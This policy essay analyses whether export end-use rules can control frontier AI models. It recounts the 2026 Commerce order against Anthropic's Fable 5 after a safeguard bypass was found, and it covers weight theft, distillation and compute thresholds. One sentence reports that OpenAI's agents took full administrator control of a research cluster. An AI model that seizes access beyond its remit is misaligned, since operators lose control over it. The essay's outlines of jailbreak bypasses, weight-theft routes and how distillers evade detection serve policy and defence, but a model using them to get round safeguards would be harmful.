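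Legislators could create a right to inspect the few companies that train the largest models, and some proposals for AI oversight borrow the idea of an inspectorate. Inspectors could check who has access to the weights, how well the company guards them and what its tests have found. They could not tell from the files how the model would be used, and they could not inspect a copy on an unknown machine. Publishing the weights would make inspection harder still, since every downloader's computer would be a possible site. The OPCW already faces a small version of this problem. Its *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* acknowledges that people can make chemical weapons in domestic settings.

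*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* takes nuclear institutions as its model, but another difference weakens the comparison even when developers cooperate. Nuclear inspectors know what 8 kilograms of plutonium can do before anyone shapes it into a bomb, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. An AI inspector would therefore have to discover the danger as well as guard against it.

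How long governments have to respond to a diversion or theft depends on the kind of harm. A country that diverts used reactor fuel still needs months to make the parts of a bomb, and Pakistan took years to turn A. Q. Khan's centrifuge designs into a working plant. Someone with stolen model weights and suitable servers can have the model running within hours. Governments may still have time to stop a thief who needs a laboratory to grow a pathogen, but they might not learn of the theft until the thief uses the model in a cyberattack.

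## What happened when an end-use clause was applied to an AI model?

After BIS stopped enforcing its control on model weights in May 2025, the catch-all clauses were the main export rule the government could still use to restrict a closed model. The Commerce Department first used one this way in June 2026, against two models from the American company Anthropic, and withdrew the restriction 18 days later.

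### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look risky. A weaker model answers those requests instead.

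Anthropic had told officials several times that the release was coming, and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials.

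On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm, according to the company, a government caller gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The is-informed letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes its central order, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in San Francisco. American customers in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

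On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the version with more safeguards. Officials could choose who received Mythos 5 but not who signed up for Fable 5.

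On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. According to Frenkel and Swanson in The New York Times, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for these and future models. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, gave the government's account the day after the letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes his claim that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. He also said officials acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic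 refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday night, described a demonstration that had found a few minor flaws, all previously known. Its 30 June account was a little more serious. The Amazon researchers had found several vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. But Anthropic reported that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same code.

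Anthropic's account is easier to check because the company named the models it tested, while the government published no evidence. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake, since it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Axios that the order went far beyond anything in Amazon's report and that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions ordinary defenders ask. She is an independent expert, although it was Anthropic that showed her the report. Amazon had little reason to exaggerate a fault in a company it partly owns.

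Both sides may have been partly right. The bypass could be trivial and still show officials that the safeguards on a very capable hacking model might fail in a worse way. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. On that reading, officials were mostly worried about the underlying model, and Amazon's report gave them a reason to act that week.

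### How a clause about spies covered every foreigner

Lutnick cited two powers. The first was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

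Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he cited the danger of Chinese or Russian military use. Both accounts could be accurate if he named the risk that the clause requires but gave no facts to support it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

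The clause can reach beyond the listed countries because it covers diversion as well as direct sales. If BIS suspects that a trading firm in Dubai will pass pumps to Russian military intelligence, it can require a licence for the sale to Dubai. Any customer of an online model could likewise be a front. A Russian officer could open an account under a Canadian name, or pay a student in Brazil to type in the questions. An official who wants to eliminate that risk has to cover every country.

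This reasoning has no natural limit. A spy could also use a good laptop, and could hire an American student as easily as a Brazilian one. The result is odder still under the rule on deemed exports, which treats a release to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as an export to Canada, a country the military-intelligence clause does not cover. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign spies some factual basis, but calls a licence requirement for every foreigner, regardless of country or end use, unprecedented.

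Semafor reports that officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If that was the problem, BIS could have written a narrower letter naming the partner, much as it names suspicious trading firms.

The power over emerging technologies is a better basis for a worldwide rule, since it is not tied to particular countries, but it has a procedural problem. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read the Act as requiring. The end-use clause needs no such process but covers only some countries' spies. Lutnick seems to have used the clause's faster procedure to impose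 a rule with the Act's broader scope.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both powers apply only to exports and similar transfers. When a customer in Canada asks Fable 5 to check a program, the model runs on a server and the customer receives the answer but never the weights. Lutnick's order still treated this access as a transfer of the model.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things that the government might have been trying to control:

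- The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a rule on weights would affect only the employees who can reach them, possibly including the researchers who were needed to fix the safeguards.
- Some answers might count as controlled technology, if they contain information necessary to make or use a controlled item such as hacking software. But the order covered every answer, including recipes, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the models would help somebody make.
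- Access to the running model is what the order restricted, and export law has the least to say about it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written to companies about online services three times. In 2009 it said that renting out computing power fell outside the export regulations and that providers need not ask about their customers' nationality. In 2011 it advised that these providers need no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. In the third letter, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found that no software is exported when customers use it online without downloading it.

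These letters do not settle the matter against the government, because in each BIS answered one company's question about particular facts. In 2014, BIS added that there might still be an export of technology in such a case, which leaves room for the argument about answers. In 2009, it warned that a provider needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly help a chemical or biological weapons project, or a missile project in certain countries. That warning is an ordinary end-use rule with a knowledge test, so it would have covered a provider who knew that a customer was designing a missile, but not one with millions of customers it knew nothing about.

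The government's case is weaker still for foreigners inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access does not count because it reveals nothing. The government might answer that access amounts to release because customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. In response, the Harvard Law Review essay points to the deemed-export rule's exclusion for machine-readable object code, which applies even though an engineer can, with effort, work backwards from object code to something like the source code. The comparison helps only foreigners in the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. For the customer in Canada, the dispute is about whether Anthropic sent anything at all.

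The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software. This seems doubtful because the public could use Fable 5 but could not get a copy and pass it on. The essay also considers whether the Treasury Department could have acted instead, since its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

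### The Remote Access Security Act and the lawsuit

Congress was already considering a law that would have removed much of this doubt. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's access over a network to an item under American export jurisdiction. The Secretary would first have to decide that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that supporters were still campaigning for the Act on 25 June.

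The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked the power that Lutnick used five months later. The bill is good evidence of what members believed, but weaker evidence of what the law allowed. Legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have, and a Democratic supporter, Gabe Amo, said only that existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. Members were also talking about Chinese companies that rent American chips, not about people who chat with a model.

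The bill would not have prevented an order like the one in June. It would let BIS control access and choose which items, countries and users to cover. It would require the department to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations, including their likely effect on the economy, but a private letter to one company does not seem to count as a regulation.

The only known court challenge came from a customer, the litigation software startup Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to the model. The company also argued that the government had gone beyond the Export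 Control Reform Act and that the model and its answers were informational materials.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The next company to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty. It may also have the same reason not to sue, since negotiation restored access to Anthropic's models in less than three weeks and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer.

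### An end-use clause that worked as a ban

The letter did much better on timing than most end-use rules. Anthropic shut both models down within hours, and it knew of no harm from the bypass. The shutdown was possible only because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. If the company had published them on 9 June, the government could not have had the models shut down on 12 June. But BIS could have sent the letter earlier, because it can send one before anyone orders the item, and officials had known about the release in advance.

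The order handled the exporter's lack of knowledge badly. An is-informed letter normally spares the exporter from guessing about its customers, but this one required Anthropic to determine their nationality instead of their purpose, and it could do neither. It had never needed to know their nationality, because BIS had told cloud companies in 2009 that they did not need to consider it.

Shutting off everyone was the only safe way to comply that evening, because a hasty nationality check could have let some foreigners through. Suppose Fable 5 had 100 million users, half of them foreign, and the check wrongly passed one foreigner in a thousand. Anthropic would then have given 50,000 people access without a licence, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

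Even a perfect check would not have revealed a user's purpose. A security engineer at a Canadian hospital and an officer in Russian military intelligence might send the model identical requests to find flaws in the same program, the engineer to repair them and the officer to exploit them.

The order applied fully to Anthropic, and its influence extended beyond its wording. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of government-approved partners. No letter to OpenAI has been made public. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," one person familiar with the matter told Axios. But the order could not bind foreign developers, some of whose models already had the ability that Amazon had demonstrated.

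Each step in June depended on something other than end use:

| Date | What the government did | Who could use the models | What the decision turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence for every foreign person | No customers | The model's abilities and a suspected gap in its safeguards |
| 26 June | Exempted listed organisations | Mythos 5: the listed organisations. Fable 5: nobody | Who the user was |
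| 30 June | Withdrew the requirement | Fable 5: the public, from 1 July. Mythos 5: approved organisations | New safeguards and Anthropic's promises |

The reasons officials gave concerned the model's capability, not what a particular customer wanted to do with it. One said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Officials did not consider other models national security threats because those models did not pass the bar Mythos had set, and any model at that level would have to go through the administration.

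The June order used a legal clause about end use to regulate the model itself, since it stopped a hospital's security team and a spy alike. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, instead sees the episode as part of a move from regulating models towards regulating their use. He is right that the weights stayed in the United States while the capability crossed borders, but regulators who cared about use would have asked why people wanted the model.

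### Speed and standards

The best defence of the order is that officials had no other quick way to act. The executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme with no mechanism to stop a release (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, The Irish Times, 2026). If officials believed that hundreds of millions of people could get around the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool, waiting months for a new regulation would have been irresponsible. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, concede in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that a model of this kind could give a hostile group real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its guardrails failed.

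Before the government withdrew the order, Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. How much this helped depends on how serious the bypass was, which is disputed. If weaker models could do the same work, blocking the technique did very little to hinder attackers. Anthropic's other promises, such as giving the government early access to new models and their safeguards, may matter more, though the company describes some of them as a continuation of earlier work.

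Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July, saying that "it wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that technical assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts do not seem to have shared its alarm about the old ones. The letter came less than 24 hours after Amazon's call, which left little time for any evaluation.

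Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through the interagency review that ordinary licence applications get, and said it did not need to. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A quick decision by one department is easier to justify when it affects one buyer than when it affects every foreigner.

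Critics in both parties objected to the lack of a standard. The four House members asked for the criteria behind the decision, whether other models had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all the same way. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the hearing that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

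Without a standard, it is hard to rule out that officials singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. These events suggest that Anthropic was targeted, but the Commerce Department settled within three weeks, and OpenAI also faced restrictions. A published test would have protected the company from being singled out and the government from the suspicion that it had done so.

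The order also kept the models from people who would have used them for defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because allies were supposed to be using the models then to protect their own systems. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect on American laboratories when they write that the ban shut most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own best models. They reason that up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born, but many of those engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them. Still, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff only after two weeks.

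Anthropic wants officials to have the power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute. Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward, given that the June scheme is voluntary. Kessler answered that the June letter had shown companies that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread. The threat may well persuade companies to cooperate, but it relies on a reading of export law that no court has tested.

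Mayer Brown suggests a more regular method within existing export law. BIS could publish a temporary control-list entry describing the technical features of the models it is worried about. Developers could then check a new model against the entry before release, and officials would have to explain why one model met the description and another with similar abilities did not.

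## Can end-use rules stop theft or copying of a model?

The government could take Fable 5 offline in an evening because Anthropic held the weights and obeyed the letter. But people can get a dangerous capability without dealing with an exporter. They can steal the weights, copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, or develop the same abilities themselves. End-use rules come too late to stop theft and do not apply to independent development. They can help against copying if the company that runs the model looks for it. Once someone has a capability, the rules can make it slower and more expensive to use.

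### Stealing the weights

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, for its study of how to protect model weights. It focused on weights because they contain the results of all the expensive work of developing a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND estimated that running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). At that price, a thief could produce about 750,000 words for five dollars. The thief would also need the model's architecture, meaning how the weights fit together, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

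RAND sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and matches each group with a security level that should usually stop it.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

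RAND lists ways to steal model weights, including stolen passwords, software flaws, compromised suppliers, bribed employees and physical break-ins. It included only routes that attackers had already used elsewhere or that the experts thought likely. A company therefore can't protect its weights just by hiring good programmers.

In one respect, weights are easier to protect than the centrifuge designs that Khan took. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not its weights, which take up terabytes for a leading model. Most staff need only to run the model, so a company can give them an interface that does not let them copy the file. If a model takes up two terabytes and the company lets only 20 gigabytes a day leave the machines that store it, a thief would need 100 days to get it all out.

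It is hard to tell how well laboratories meet RAND's levels in 2026. California makes large developers publish their security plans, but officials have no independent way to check them. OpenAI's account of the July incident provides some worrying evidence. Its agents gained full administrator control of a research cluster. They started inside the company's network, so this does not prove that an outsider could get in, but a company at level 3 should be able to stop insiders. In 2024, RAND warned that adequate security would take far more investment than companies seemed likely to make.

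RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023, Meta gave a language model to researchers who applied and accepted a licence barring commercial use. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online. Meta had checked who the recipients were and what they wanted the model for, but its conditions bound only them, and anyone else could then download the weights.

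In April 2026, unauthorised users got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. This is less serious than a theft of weights, because the model still runs on servers that Anthropic controls, so it can shut intruders out. But vetting customers would not have kept these users out, because vetting only screens people who ask for access.

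An end-use rule applies too late to stop theft, as the power station example showed. The developer may also not know that a copy exists, and the thief may be in a country that will not extradite him. At most, the rule gives prosecutors another charge. For example, an employee who knowingly sends stolen weights to a foreign missile programme could be charged with exporting them without a licence as well as with theft.

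Laws against theft work somewhat better than end-use rules because police can arrest people for planning or attempting a theft, but these laws are unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence officer who stays in their own country. The only rule that applies in time to stop that officer is one requiring the developer to protect its model weights. The developer knows where the weights are, and a court can enforce the rule against it.

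### Copying through a model's answers

Distillation can copy a model without taking its weights. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying leading models this way. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, these Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but complain that the companies broke the developers' terms of use on a huge scale and that copying is the core of how they build models.

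Anthropic has published more detailed figures, though only for its own models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributes 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes later campaigns by seven companies and gives totals for five of them.

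| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These totals measure how much the companies took, not how much their models improved. They also come from a company that wants protection from these competitors.

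### Why a single question looks innocent

The totals are very large, but each account can send fewer requests a day than a student writing an essay might. Xiaomi spread its requests over more than 1,500 accounts, an average of about 13 a day per account. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account.

The content of the requests looks ordinary too. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which a real analyst could easily write. Anthropic also alleges that some requests came from customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek who wanted help with real problems, such as fixing a program. It says the two companies secretly forwarded these requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved some of the exchanges for training.

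Other exchanges became training data only later. Some middlemen who resell access to Claude record their customers' questions and the model's answers, and SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought such records. As with the bankrupt dairy whose creditors sold the pumps, the original customers had an honest purpose, so questioning them would not have revealed the later use.

A company can notice copying by comparing many accounts. Variations of the data-analyst prompt may arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts may share payment details or send requests at the same moments. The agencies also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Traffic can also shift suddenly, as it did when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic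 to it within 24 hours.

No single developer can see all of this, because the copiers spread their requests over several models, cloud companies and resellers. The agencies therefore want these companies to share what they find. Sharing would work roughly as an is-informed letter does for pumps, because a company that learns of a suspicious network from another can look for it directly. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that competing laboratories have no established way to share such findings, and that the agencies did not propose who should organise the sharing.

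Honest customers can produce the same patterns as copiers. A bank that tests a model on 50,000 old documents sends repetitive requests in bulk, and so does a researcher running a benchmark. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers without telling them, since a copier who knows would switch accounts. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that customers wrongly suspected of copying get worse answers and have no way of finding out.

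Anthropic also requires some suspicious users to verify their identity. This seems fairer, because the bank learns that something is wrong and can clear it up, but it is easier to evade, since the middlemen already use false identities and stolen cards.

### A private end-use rule

Developers' own terms of use already work somewhat like an end-use rule. They prohibit this kind of copying, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. These terms apply early enough, from the first question, but they have not stopped the copying because the company can't tell which customers are breaking them and has little power over the ones in Beijing.

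Detection can come early enough to help, as when Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But researchers have produced capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, so a developer that needs tens of thousands of similar requests to see a pattern may already have given away a useful amount of training data.

Limiting what a model will do has had some success. According to Anthropic, its safeguards led Z.AI to give up trying to copy Fable 5's hacking skills. Z.AI's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. Restricting who can use a model may therefore be the best protection against distillation, although it keeps the model from many honest customers.

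Refusing dangerous questions is not enough to keep a model's dangerous abilities from being copied. Anthropic's research found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers hardly mention those subjects. This happens because the copy learns to reason better in general. A developer that looked only for questions about viruses would miss this kind of copying.

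The US government has begun to add public law to these private terms. In April, the White House made the first formal accusation that China was running "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That month, a House committee voted 43 to 0 to approve the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of the foreign companies responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

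The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, argues that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably not enough to stop state-backed copying. It supports the bill but thinks the bill defines copying too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. That criticism is fair, since a developer could make more conduct punishable under federal law just by rewriting its contract.

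### How strong is the evidence?

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation common practice, pointed out that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry attributed Chinese AI to self-reliance. It did not dispute the specific claims about each company, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

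Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had already accused Moonshot in July of using Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee joked in reply that the company must have set a world record, since K3 appeared only about two weeks after Fable 5 went on sale on 1 July (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese news item). The timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 explains most of what K3 can do, but it doesn't rule out some use, because Fable 5 was also on sale for three days in June and a company can add new material late in training.

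*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, credited K3's performance to new designs and a more efficient training method. Dean Ball, who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, criticised Moonshot for publishing the weights but conceded that distillation could not account for how well the model performs. As a competitor, he had little reason to concede this unless he believed it. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers complained that the White House had offered no evidence.

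The dates in the agencies' account are inconsistent. They describe DeepSeek as copying American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1 to early 2025. But their list of copied models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek's later model updates may explain this, or the agencies may have merged several campaigns. The agencies also claim that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5, while Anthropic's September account is mostly about its Opus models.

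There is good evidence that several Chinese companies copied American models on a large scale. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers, and other developers saw the same networks. The evidence that copying is the core of these companies' work is much weaker. The agencies also wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying, not that it directed it. How much Chinese developers depend on copying matters for policy, because stopping it would hold them back much longer if they relied mainly on it than if they were already strong without it.

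### Catching up without copying

Rivals can also reach the same ability through their own research. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, less than six weeks after Fable 5's first release, the model took first place in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). 李 reports that it was the first open-weight model to beat all the closed ones in that ranking.

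That ranking is poor evidence about hacking, the ability that led officials to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's tests in June are more relevant. They showed that one of Moonshot's models could write the same attack code that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5, so there was no lag on that narrow task. But a model that can exploit one known flaw may be far worse than Mythos 5 at finding new ones in many programs. A single figure for the lag of open-weight models averages over very different abilities.

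News reports suggest that the overall gap may grow. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecast a gap of up to nine months and attributed it to export controls, the state of China's own chips and the crackdown on distillation.

An end-use rule on one developer's model does not affect a rival that develops its own. No customer has misused the first model, its developer knows nothing about the rival's training runs, and American law has little power over a laboratory in Beijing. The rule would work no better if the rival had made some of its progress by copying, because officials would still have to deal with a new model on someone else's servers.

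### What can still help afterwards

After a capability has spread, governments can punish people who misuse it, but misuse is easy to detect only while the model runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped make weapons.

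A company that can see what users are doing may still be unable to judge their purpose. Two groups of researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, which can lead to painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concluded that it could not reliably tell what such users intend. It banned their accounts for evading its location restrictions, not for the research. For the most advanced biology, it now favours giving access only to users it has checked.

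Governments can also sanction companies. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Officials will normally refuse licences to supply them. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Officials can act on that basis without proving that any chips were diverted, but Megaspeed had already bought billions of dollars' worth of servers by then.

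*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests using the same list against companies that copy models. Listing would probably hurt resellers more than laboratories, because Chinese developers already have trouble buying American chips, while resellers depend entirely on American accounts and cloud services. But resellers can reopen under new names, as front companies do. In the spring, Lawfare doubted that the White House's plans would do much to deter China's laboratories.

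Computing power is the most useful thing left to deny Chinese developers. Copying a model also requires it, because a company has to train its own model on the answers it collects. November's rule on remote computing therefore limits these developers whether they copy or do their own research. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

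A realistic guess is that this would cause a delay of a few months, not several years. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest one is on average three months old. If it releases one every 12 months, the average is six months. Moving from the first schedule to the second would therefore add about three months to its average lag, and up to six months just before each release. The lag could grow more if a lack of computing power also made each new model weaker. It would be smaller if Moonshot kept some access abroad, bought smuggled chips or moved to Chinese ones.

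The delay applies only to the next model, since people who have already downloaded K3 can keep using it.

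## Which other triggers could catch what end-use rules miss?

A rule meant to keep a dangerous model from spreading has to apply before the developer publishes the model. The four main ways lawmakers can do this are to set a limit on training computation, test what the model can do, regulate the company that builds it, or require the company to get approval before releasing or using it.

Three federal bills from 2026 combine these triggers differently. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. Congress has not passed any of them.

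*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

A law with an early trigger also needs to impose a useful duty. If it applied from the first day of training but required only an annual report, it would not prevent theft of the model.

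### Compute thresholds

The FRONTIER Act covers models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as California's SB 53. The count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer falls under the act as soon as it starts such a run.

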